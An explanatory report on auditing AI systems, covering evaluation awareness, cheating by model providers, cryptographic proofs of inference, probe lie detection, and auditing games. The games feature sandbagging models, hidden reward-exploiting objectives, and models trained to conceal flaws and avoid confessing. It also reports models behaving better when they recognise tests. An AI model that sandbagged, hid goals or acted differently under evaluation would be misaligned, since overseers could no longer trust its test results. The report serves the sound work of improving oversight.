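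In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. They scored the answers by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Newer models seem to be getting better at telling tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from tests of capability. In a note that METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models often notice that the setting looks fake or that the task is a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave.

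This is worrying because a model could show its full ability in capability tests and still behave better than usual in alignment tests. But the finding is about what models can recognise, and it doesn't show that they act on this or how often they mistake real work for a test.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real records or mixing them with real requests. For the hiring program, they could submit test applications among genuine ones, which would also stop the employer from treating the tests specially. Tests are harder to disguise when the system is an agent that controls software, because the auditors need a convincing copy of a company's systems in which the agent can do no damage.

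### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Auditors also test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. A success proves that it can, but a failure may mean only that the testers used poor instructions or gave it too little time. If a model fails all 300 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate with that set-up, at 95% confidence, but a determined attacker might find a better set-up.

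METR's best-known measure of general capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time that people with the right skills took to do it. METR has the model attempt the same tasks and estimates the length at which it would succeed on 50% of them.

Measuring a model's time horizon requires some tasks that are too hard for the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models. If a model passes nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long, but not how long. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

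A few tasks can have a big effect on the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, most models' time horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes the difference to the model's high scores on one group of research tasks. Those scores appeared to be legitimate, rather than a result of the model having seen the answers.

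The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks allowing for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. METR also averages only the times of people who finished a task, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

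That analysis also found that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless the people who did the harder tasks were also more skilled, which the analysis couldn't test. But an auditor deciding whether a particular model is below a danger threshold needs that model's own horizon.

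METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. No program can mark work like this, so each result takes experts' time and depends partly on their opinions.

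Companies' own figures also show a gap between tests and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These agents are newer than Opus 4.6, yet they succeeded less than 50% of the time on tasks shorter than the bottom of that model's range.

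In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He is probably right about office and research work, where tasks are messy and success is hard to define, although OpenAI's figures are internal estimates and its tasks differ from METR's. The argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, and an automatic test can usually detect this just as quickly, so test scores may be a better guide to real ability.

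Auditors could keep building harder tests, but these are getting more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make. Newer tests cost more, and testers also have to pay skilled people to attempt tasks that take days. Asking researchers for their opinion is cheaper. The post cites a case where researchers judged that Claude couldn't yet fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but an independent auditor shouldn't rely on their judgement alone if they also work for the model's developer.

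## Auditing a model the auditor may not inspect: theoretical limits and cryptographic checks

The calculations in the previous section assume that the test answers come from the system that ordinary people use. An auditor with black-box access can't confirm this, and the company often knows or can guess who is asking.

In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators got a misleadingly good impression of the platform. A test can also go wrong without intent to deceive, as when the algorithm under study changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation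 on Facebook.

### What one answer reveals about the next

How much auditors learn from an answer depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose they know that a hiring program passes everyone whose test score reaches some cutoff, but they don't know the cutoff. If it rejects an applicant with 69 points and passes one with 70, they know what it will do with everyone else. But if the program could follow any rule, they learn nothing from those two answers about an applicant with 71 points.

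A random sample still gives a good estimate for a flexible program, as long as the program stays the same and treats the auditors' applicants like any others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers an owner who may change the model after the audit. The auditor knows what family of models the owner uses, and the owner may switch to any other model in that family that would have given the same answers to the auditor's questions. An audit is manipulation-proof if every such model has nearly the same gap between groups. For the cutoff rule, two well-chosen questions are enough. The paper concludes that no efficient audit of this kind exists for models flexible enough to fit almost any data, and that the owner can cheat without losing much accuracy. It recommends that regulators get more than black-box access or require some form of certificate.

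This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that companies switch models after audits, and the threat of a large fine might stop them. But it means the auditor is relying on that threat, or on the company's honesty, as well as on the model's answers.

### How few answers a company would have to change

A company could also keep its model and misreport some of the answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many it would have to change to pass a fairness test, assuming that it knows which questions belong to the audit and which group each applicant is in:

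changed answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 200 men and 200 women, changing two answers is enough to bring a gap that is one percentage point over the limit down to the limit. The hiring program in the earlier audit had a gap of 8 points and a limit of 5, so it would take six changed answers.

Auditors can defend themselves by including applications whose true results they already know, perhaps because they submitted them earlier through the employer's public website. If the company changes m of n answers and can't recognise the k known ones, the chance that the auditors catch at least one change is

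1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 50 known answers, auditors would catch six changes in 400 about 53% of the time, but two changes only about 22% of the time. Many auditors couldn't collect enough known answers to be confident of catching so few changes.

Godinot and colleagues proposed a way to make cheating harder and tested it in experiments. The company has to answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which ones the auditor will check. It sends the auditor a digest that commits it to all its answers, and the auditor uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, to collect some of them without revealing which. A company that wants to hide a gap has to change many more answers, which makes the cheating easier to detect.

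### Why there can't be one checker for every program

If auditors can't rely on answers, they can't turn instead to a program that reads any other program and decides whether it is safe, because no such program can exist. This follows from Rice's theorem, from 1953, which covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

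The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever leaks a patient's record. For any program P that has no access to the records, we could write a new program that runs P and then leaks a record. The new program leaks a record only if P stops, so the checker could also tell whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

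Auditors can still check particular programs, and a checker can be useful without deciding every case, as long as it abstains when it can't reach an answer. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that any checker that never gives a wrong answer has to abstain on some program, even though people who trust the checker can easily prove that the program will stop. But they construct that program around the checker, so an auditor is unlikely to come across anything like it in a hiring tool. An auditor can also refuse to certify software that the checker can't handle, which gives developers a reason to write simpler software.

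The theorem doesn't apply to many AI models. A fixed neural network performs a limited number of steps on a limited number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But a language model that recognises 150,000 different tokens (words or parts of words) can receive more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test. Undecidability is more relevant to agents that write and run their own programs, although a guard can still limit what those programs do.

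### Proving which model gave the answers

Cryptography can stop a company from misreporting its model's answers to an auditor's questions, though it can't reduce the number of possible prompts. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe a way to prevent such misreporting while keeping the weights secret. An audit based on this idea would have four steps.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. It works like a fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the developer can't find different weights that match it.
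2. The auditor chooses the tests after the developer has published the commitment, so the developer can't pick weights to suit them.
3. The developer runs the model on the tests and returns the outputs with a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the committed weights produced those outputs from those inputs, and reveals nothing else about the weights.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof against the commitment. If the developer changed an answer or used another model, the check will almost certainly fail.

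The developer can combine the proofs for a set of tests into one certificate, for example to prove that a model with secret weights achieved a stated accuracy on a public set of questions.

It may seem surprising that an auditor can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A times B equals C. The auditor can pick a column of random numbers, r, and check whether

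A(Br) = Cr

If the matrices have 5,000 rows and columns, calculating AB the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, but this check takes 75 million. If C contains an error and each random number has two billion possible values, the chance that the check misses the error is at most one in two billion. In a zero-knowledge proof the auditor never sees the matrices, so the developer has to prove the results of similar random checks against the commitment.

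A proof of this kind covers only the tests the auditor asked for, unlike the earlier proofs about braking and aircraft advisories.

### How long the proofs take

These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models whose weights are public. The table compares these two systems with three others: zkLLM, an older system whose speed *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports; zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, *zkGPT*); and a prototype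 by an independent researcher (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026). The tests used different hardware and amounts of text, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 s, without a GPU | – | – |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MiB | – |
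| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 s |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would therefore be thousands of times faster. These are the developers' own measurements, but the code for both FlashProve and Sable is public, so others can repeat them. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but has not published its code.

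FlashProve still needs about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model. That is too much for every customer reply, but an audit involves far fewer replies. Suppose the hiring program were a language model that read applications of 1,024 tokens and answered "pass" or "reject". The fairness test in the previous section needed 3,900 applicants. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove all the answers in about 10 hours, and the auditor could check the proofs in about 18 hours on one ordinary processor. The developer would also need about 39 minutes to calculate the commitment.

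A bigger problem is that the proofs cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. In ordinary language models, rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once. To make the result provable, researchers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely next token as the original at only 86% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a similar difficulty with FlashProve. None of the 192 replies that researchers took from the ordinary model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A company would have to serve customers the whole-number version, or the auditor would have to accept a looser check that no longer establishes how the model produced the text.

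FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only on models that use part of their network for each token, and doesn't cover the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words. Sable covers random choices and up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, so a company with a secret model couldn't use it. With a public model, an auditor could rerun the tests, but that takes a powerful GPU, while Sable's proof takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

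Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. In its tests, these fingerprints detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. But the auditor needs a copy of the model to check the fingerprints, and the evidence is statistical.

### Running the tests in sealed hardware

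Auditors could instead rely on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that modern processors and some AI chips already offer such features.

The auditor uses remote attestation to find out what software is running. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside the sealed area and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have. The auditor checks the signature using information from the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprint with that of the software both sides agreed on. If the fingerprints match, each side can send its confidential material into the sealed area.

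Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of service, describes an arrangement it worked on with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The auditor supplies the test questions and the code that runs them, and the AI company supplies its weights. The test runs inside the sealed area, which the weights never leave, and the auditor receives only the agreed results. This also keeps the questions secret from the AI company.

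Sealed hardware can run the model in its ordinary form rather than a whole-number version, and it adds far less computing than a cryptographic proof. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its signature, and the company under audit may have the machine in its own building. A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on who holds the machine, so it is the better choice when the auditor thinks the company might go to great lengths to cheat. For most audits today, sealed hardware is probably more practical.

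### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows only that a certain model gave certain answers, so the auditor still has to choose good tests. If the test applications include no one with a career break, the auditor will miss the program's worst fault even though the proof is valid. A proof also doesn't help if the committed model detects a test and behaves better than usual, although Godinot and colleagues mention one protocol that proves facts about fairness using the data a system receives in actual use.

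The proof also doesn't cover what the company does before and after the model runs, such as changing the passing score. A chatbot company can add hidden instructions to a user's prompt, so Solberg points out that anyone checking a proof must see the full text the model received. A commitment doesn't show how the developer trained the model either. Proofs of training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the parts of the calculation it covers took about 131 seconds for a 512-token check on a model with 13 billion parameters.

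Finally, the company might pass the audit with one model and serve customers another. To detect this, someone independent has to publish the commitment of the audited model, and the company has to prove that replies to real customers came from that model. A random sample of replies is enough. Suppose the company keeps a record of every reply, and the auditor later picks 300 at random and demands proofs. If the company had used another model for 1% of its replies, this check would expose the substitution about 95% of the time, by the rule of three. Proving one reply in 1,000 with FlashProve would add less than 10% to the company's GPU use.

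The auditor should count a missing proof as a failure. Customers would have to accept that an auditor might read their conversations. Each time the company updates its model, it needs a new commitment, which takes under an hour, and new tests, which may take much longer.

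## Controlled experiments on what auditors can find

An auditor who knows that the answers came from the right model still has to find out what is wrong with it. Researchers have measured how well auditors do this in controlled experiments that vary how much access, data or time the auditors have.

### Access, queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues reported an experiment that varied access, the number of queries and computing power together. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. The researchers used its number of parameters as a proxy for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's answer. Higher levels added the score behind the answer, and then the values in the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

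The first task was to estimate a fairness gap like the one in the hiring example. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers and used the probe to estimate each one's gap from 4 to 100 queries. The second task was to detect misreported answers. The auditor asked about one applicant, and the company sometimes returned the model's response to a different one.

The third task was lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received instructions, hidden from the probe, either to be truthful or to deceive the user about simple facts, such as whether Dakar is a city. The probe had to pick out the lies.

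| Task | Effect of more data | Effect of deeper access | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Misreported answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rarely helps |
| Lies | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | AUROC rises by 0.035 at most |

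For the fairness gap, more queries helped much more than deeper access, at least when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. An error of 4 to 10 percentage points could easily change whether an employer appears to meet a 5-point limit. The benefit of a larger probe is less relevant to real audits, because some of the smallest probes used with many queries had layers only one unit wide, and an auditor can subtract one average from another without any probe.

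When the probes saw only pass-or-reject answers, they did no better than chance at spotting misreported answers, however many queries they had. A rejection looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Access to the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried details of the applicant that later layers had lost.

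These results depend on how the company cheats. Goyal and colleagues made the cheating hard to detect by substituting a similar applicant for whom the model had equal confidence. When they chose the most similar applicant with the opposite result, that applicant was usually close to the model's cutoff, and the score revealed the cheating almost every time. The probe also judged each answer separately. An auditor who already knows some of the true answers can catch misreporting without seeing inside the model.

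For lie detection, most of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. With that layer and 100 example transcripts, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, they reached 0.90, and with both they reached 0.98.

But those figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers also tested other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question when the user had stated a harmful purpose. On these, the average AUROC with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means that a probe given one lie and one honest reply would rate the lie as more suspicious only about two times in three. On one kind of lie, the probes did no better than chance with two of the models. More training data made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse on average, and more access also made it worse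 for some kinds. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie, rather than lying in general.

### What this means for access rules

A single access rule for every audit would be a mistake. A law on hiring tools should probably focus on giving auditors enough queries and applicant records rather than the model's weights. For lie detection, a company could provide the values from one hidden layer, which would probably reveal less about its trade secrets than the weights would.

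Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could also trade one resource for another. A company that refused access to its model's internals might offer more data instead. More data made up for the missing access in lie detection on Mistral, but not on average across the four language models. Full access raised the AUROC by 0.21 on Mistral and by only 0.08 on Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little for another.

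A company that misreports answers might misreport hidden values too. In the experiment, the hidden values were real but belonged to the wrong applicant. Inventing them would be harder, because values from several layers have to be consistent with each other. A rule that relies on hidden values should still require some proof that they are genuine, which sealed hardware or cryptography could provide.

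The small classifiers are a weak guide to real systems. Each had only 865 parameters, so the largest probes were more than 200 times the size of the models they audited. No auditor will have that advantage over a frontier model. The fairness probes also learned from 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a typical auditor would do worse. However, a better method might do more with the same resources.

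The lie-detection results deserve more weight because they come from full-sized language models, but they cover only one audit task. In all three tasks, auditors had no access to the training data or company documents and were not permitted to retrain the model.

### Human teams against planted flaws

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested some of these other kinds of access with an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. The model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this.

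Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. With only four teams, luck or skill could explain some of the difference, and the result doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested software on the same game later in the year of the human audit, and found that the keys to winning were a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools, which use the weights to analyse what happens inside a model.

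Auditors did badly in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately underperformed in tests. Two of the models were sandbagging. The opposing team had given some of the other three odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

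The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine internal values. They classified only one of the five models correctly, when coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. They were more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and the only model they considered fit to deploy was a sandbagger. Detectors that read internal values correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, so the team didn't rely on them much.

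The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out one sandbagger's hidden ability. Later analysis found that the same training would also have exposed the other sandbagger, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on the right test. They finished with two correct verdicts and had become less suspicious of a sandbagger they had originally flagged.

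Some honest models also improved after this training, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the training for removing sandbagging, not for detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be, which is a good reason to let auditors train models as well as look inside them. The evidence comes from one team and ten models, including five in a trial round, so it can't give a reliable error rate. But it shows how easily auditors can accuse honest models, a mistake that the Marks game didn't test for.

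### Software that searches for flaws

Software agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In 2025, Anthropic built three such agents, each a language model with tools for auditing another model.

The first agent investigated the model from the Marks game and found the model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Its score may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the Marks game while developing it. The second agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

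AuditBench, a larger test, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing references about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The most resistant ones confessed in only about 1–2% of the researchers' attempts to make them.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

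| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus making the model continue raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three methods without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
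| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods need more than an ordinary chat window but no access to the model's internals, and they can find flaws that chat misses. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue. With this method, the agent found the flaw in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model, but it rarely did so in ordinary chat.

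The second model was important because it supplied many varied prompts. Without it, the agent used the tools badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue raw text, it never did.

Tools that examine the model's internals were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it slightly on the models with the strongest training against confessing. In the lie-detection experiment, by contrast, one hidden layer helped a lot, probably because the lie detectors had been trained on labelled examples of what they had to detect, whereas the AuditBench agent had to work out what the flaw was.

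The value of internal tools can depend on the kind of bias an auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent that audited 163 models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped the agent find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias.

How the AuditBench models were trained made an even bigger difference. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents describing them. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received training that penalised confessions.

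At these rates, a clean result isn't very reassuring. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that the software never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 20% to about 10%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 16%. In practice the software will also raise false alarms, and AuditBench can't measure how many, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

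### What is left for human auditors

Human auditors still have to work out which of the software's findings are right. Anthropic's third agent, for example, found 7 behaviours by producing many worrying transcripts that a person then had to review. Running an agent more often doesn't solve this problem. If each run has a 13% chance of finding a hidden goal, ten independent runs have about a 75% chance of finding it at least once, but the auditor gets ten reports without knowing which to believe.

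Agents also misread good evidence. One AuditBench model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this, but agents mistook it for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. Adjusting the models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on these false leads.

Someone also has to decide what the software should look for. In one set of runs, the AuditBench agent could read results from the automated auditor described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage. With these results, the agent recognised overly agreeable models in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised models with a strong concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the results asked about a third as many questions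 of their own as agents that didn't. Human auditors might also ask fewer questions after reading the software's report, so they should spend some time with a system first.

After auditors find a behaviour, they need agreed criteria to judge whether it is a fault. Strong concern for animals might be welcome in a veterinary charity's chatbot and unacceptable in a farm supplier's, especially if the chatbot withholds information from customers. For the hiring program, the auditors would also need to interview recruiters and engineers.

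Auditors also need to check their own software. Anthropic's staff helped to build both the 2025 agents and AuditBench, so an auditor who used these tools on Claude would be relying on work by the company being audited. Auditors could plant flaws in private test models, see how many the software finds, and publish the detection rate with the audit. The developer shouldn't see the test models, or it could train its own models to hide the same clues.

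### Planted flaws and natural ones

A detection rate for planted flaws is a good guide to real audits only if natural flaws are about as hard to find. Some evidence suggests that planted flaws are easier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activations of 33 models before and after training for a narrow purpose. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed the subject of the training, and an agent that could see them did much better than one that could only query the model. Ordinary training uses more varied material, so it would probably leave weaker and more scattered traces.

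Planting a behaviour carelessly may also make it easier for an auditor to find. In *How to train your model organism*, one of the internal tools tended to reveal less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because their makers may design them to defeat auditors. The sandbagging models in the game by Taylor and colleagues had learned directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. If a model developed the behaviour by itself, its plan might show in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

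Nobody knows which planted flaws are most like natural ones, and the choice matters a lot because success rates range from 22% to 51% depending on how researchers trained the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also states that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

Automated auditors find problems that nobody planted. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions, and it brought out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. But nobody has a complete list of those models' flaws, so nobody can say what share Petri found.

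Flaws discovered after a model's release could provide a more realistic test. An auditor could run the same software on the version of the model that had the flaw and count how often it found the flaw. Companies would have to keep old versions of their models, and the auditing software would need to be based on a model that wasn't trained on text about the flaw.

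## Field evidence on who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

The auditors in these experiments had good reason to report the flaws they found. A commercial auditor may have an incentive to withhold them, especially if the company being audited also chooses next year's auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

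Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its smoke and waste water. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories still all described the reports as unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

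The trial covered 473 factories, a randomly chosen half of which came under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

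Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. The new rules cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the results held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the old rules with its audits under the new ones. This suggests that the false reports came more from the way the market worked than from a few dishonest firms.

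The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make a factory in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest factories improved most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

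The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win more customers. And if the fee were too low, even an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the readings.

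### How far the trial carries over to AI

AI evaluators feel a similar pressure. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, and she asks what they avoid saying, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, and it points to cautious wording or unasked questions rather than invented results. A back-check that only repeats the measurements wouldn't catch either problem.

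The Gujarat rules would probably work well for audits of hiring software. An auditor can measure the gap between men's and women's pass rates, and a second auditor can check it by running the same applications through the same software a week later. Many firms could do these audits, so a regulator could assign auditors at random.

Audits of frontier developers are a worse fit. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so a second expert's disagreement wouldn't prove that the first was biased. Few organisations have the skills to do these audits, and some audits need a particular specialist.

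Back-checks also work better when each auditor has many clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 factories a year. If each of 15 audits had a 20% chance of a back-check, the team would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding back-checks altogether. At the same rate, an auditor whose only client was one AI company would avoid a back-check 80% of the time. To get the same deterrent, a regulator would have to repeat almost every audit.

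The improvement in the factories also depended on the regulator's power to punish them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Better auditors may improve the reports without improving the models if companies face no consequences for a bad audit.

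### Credit ratings and online platforms

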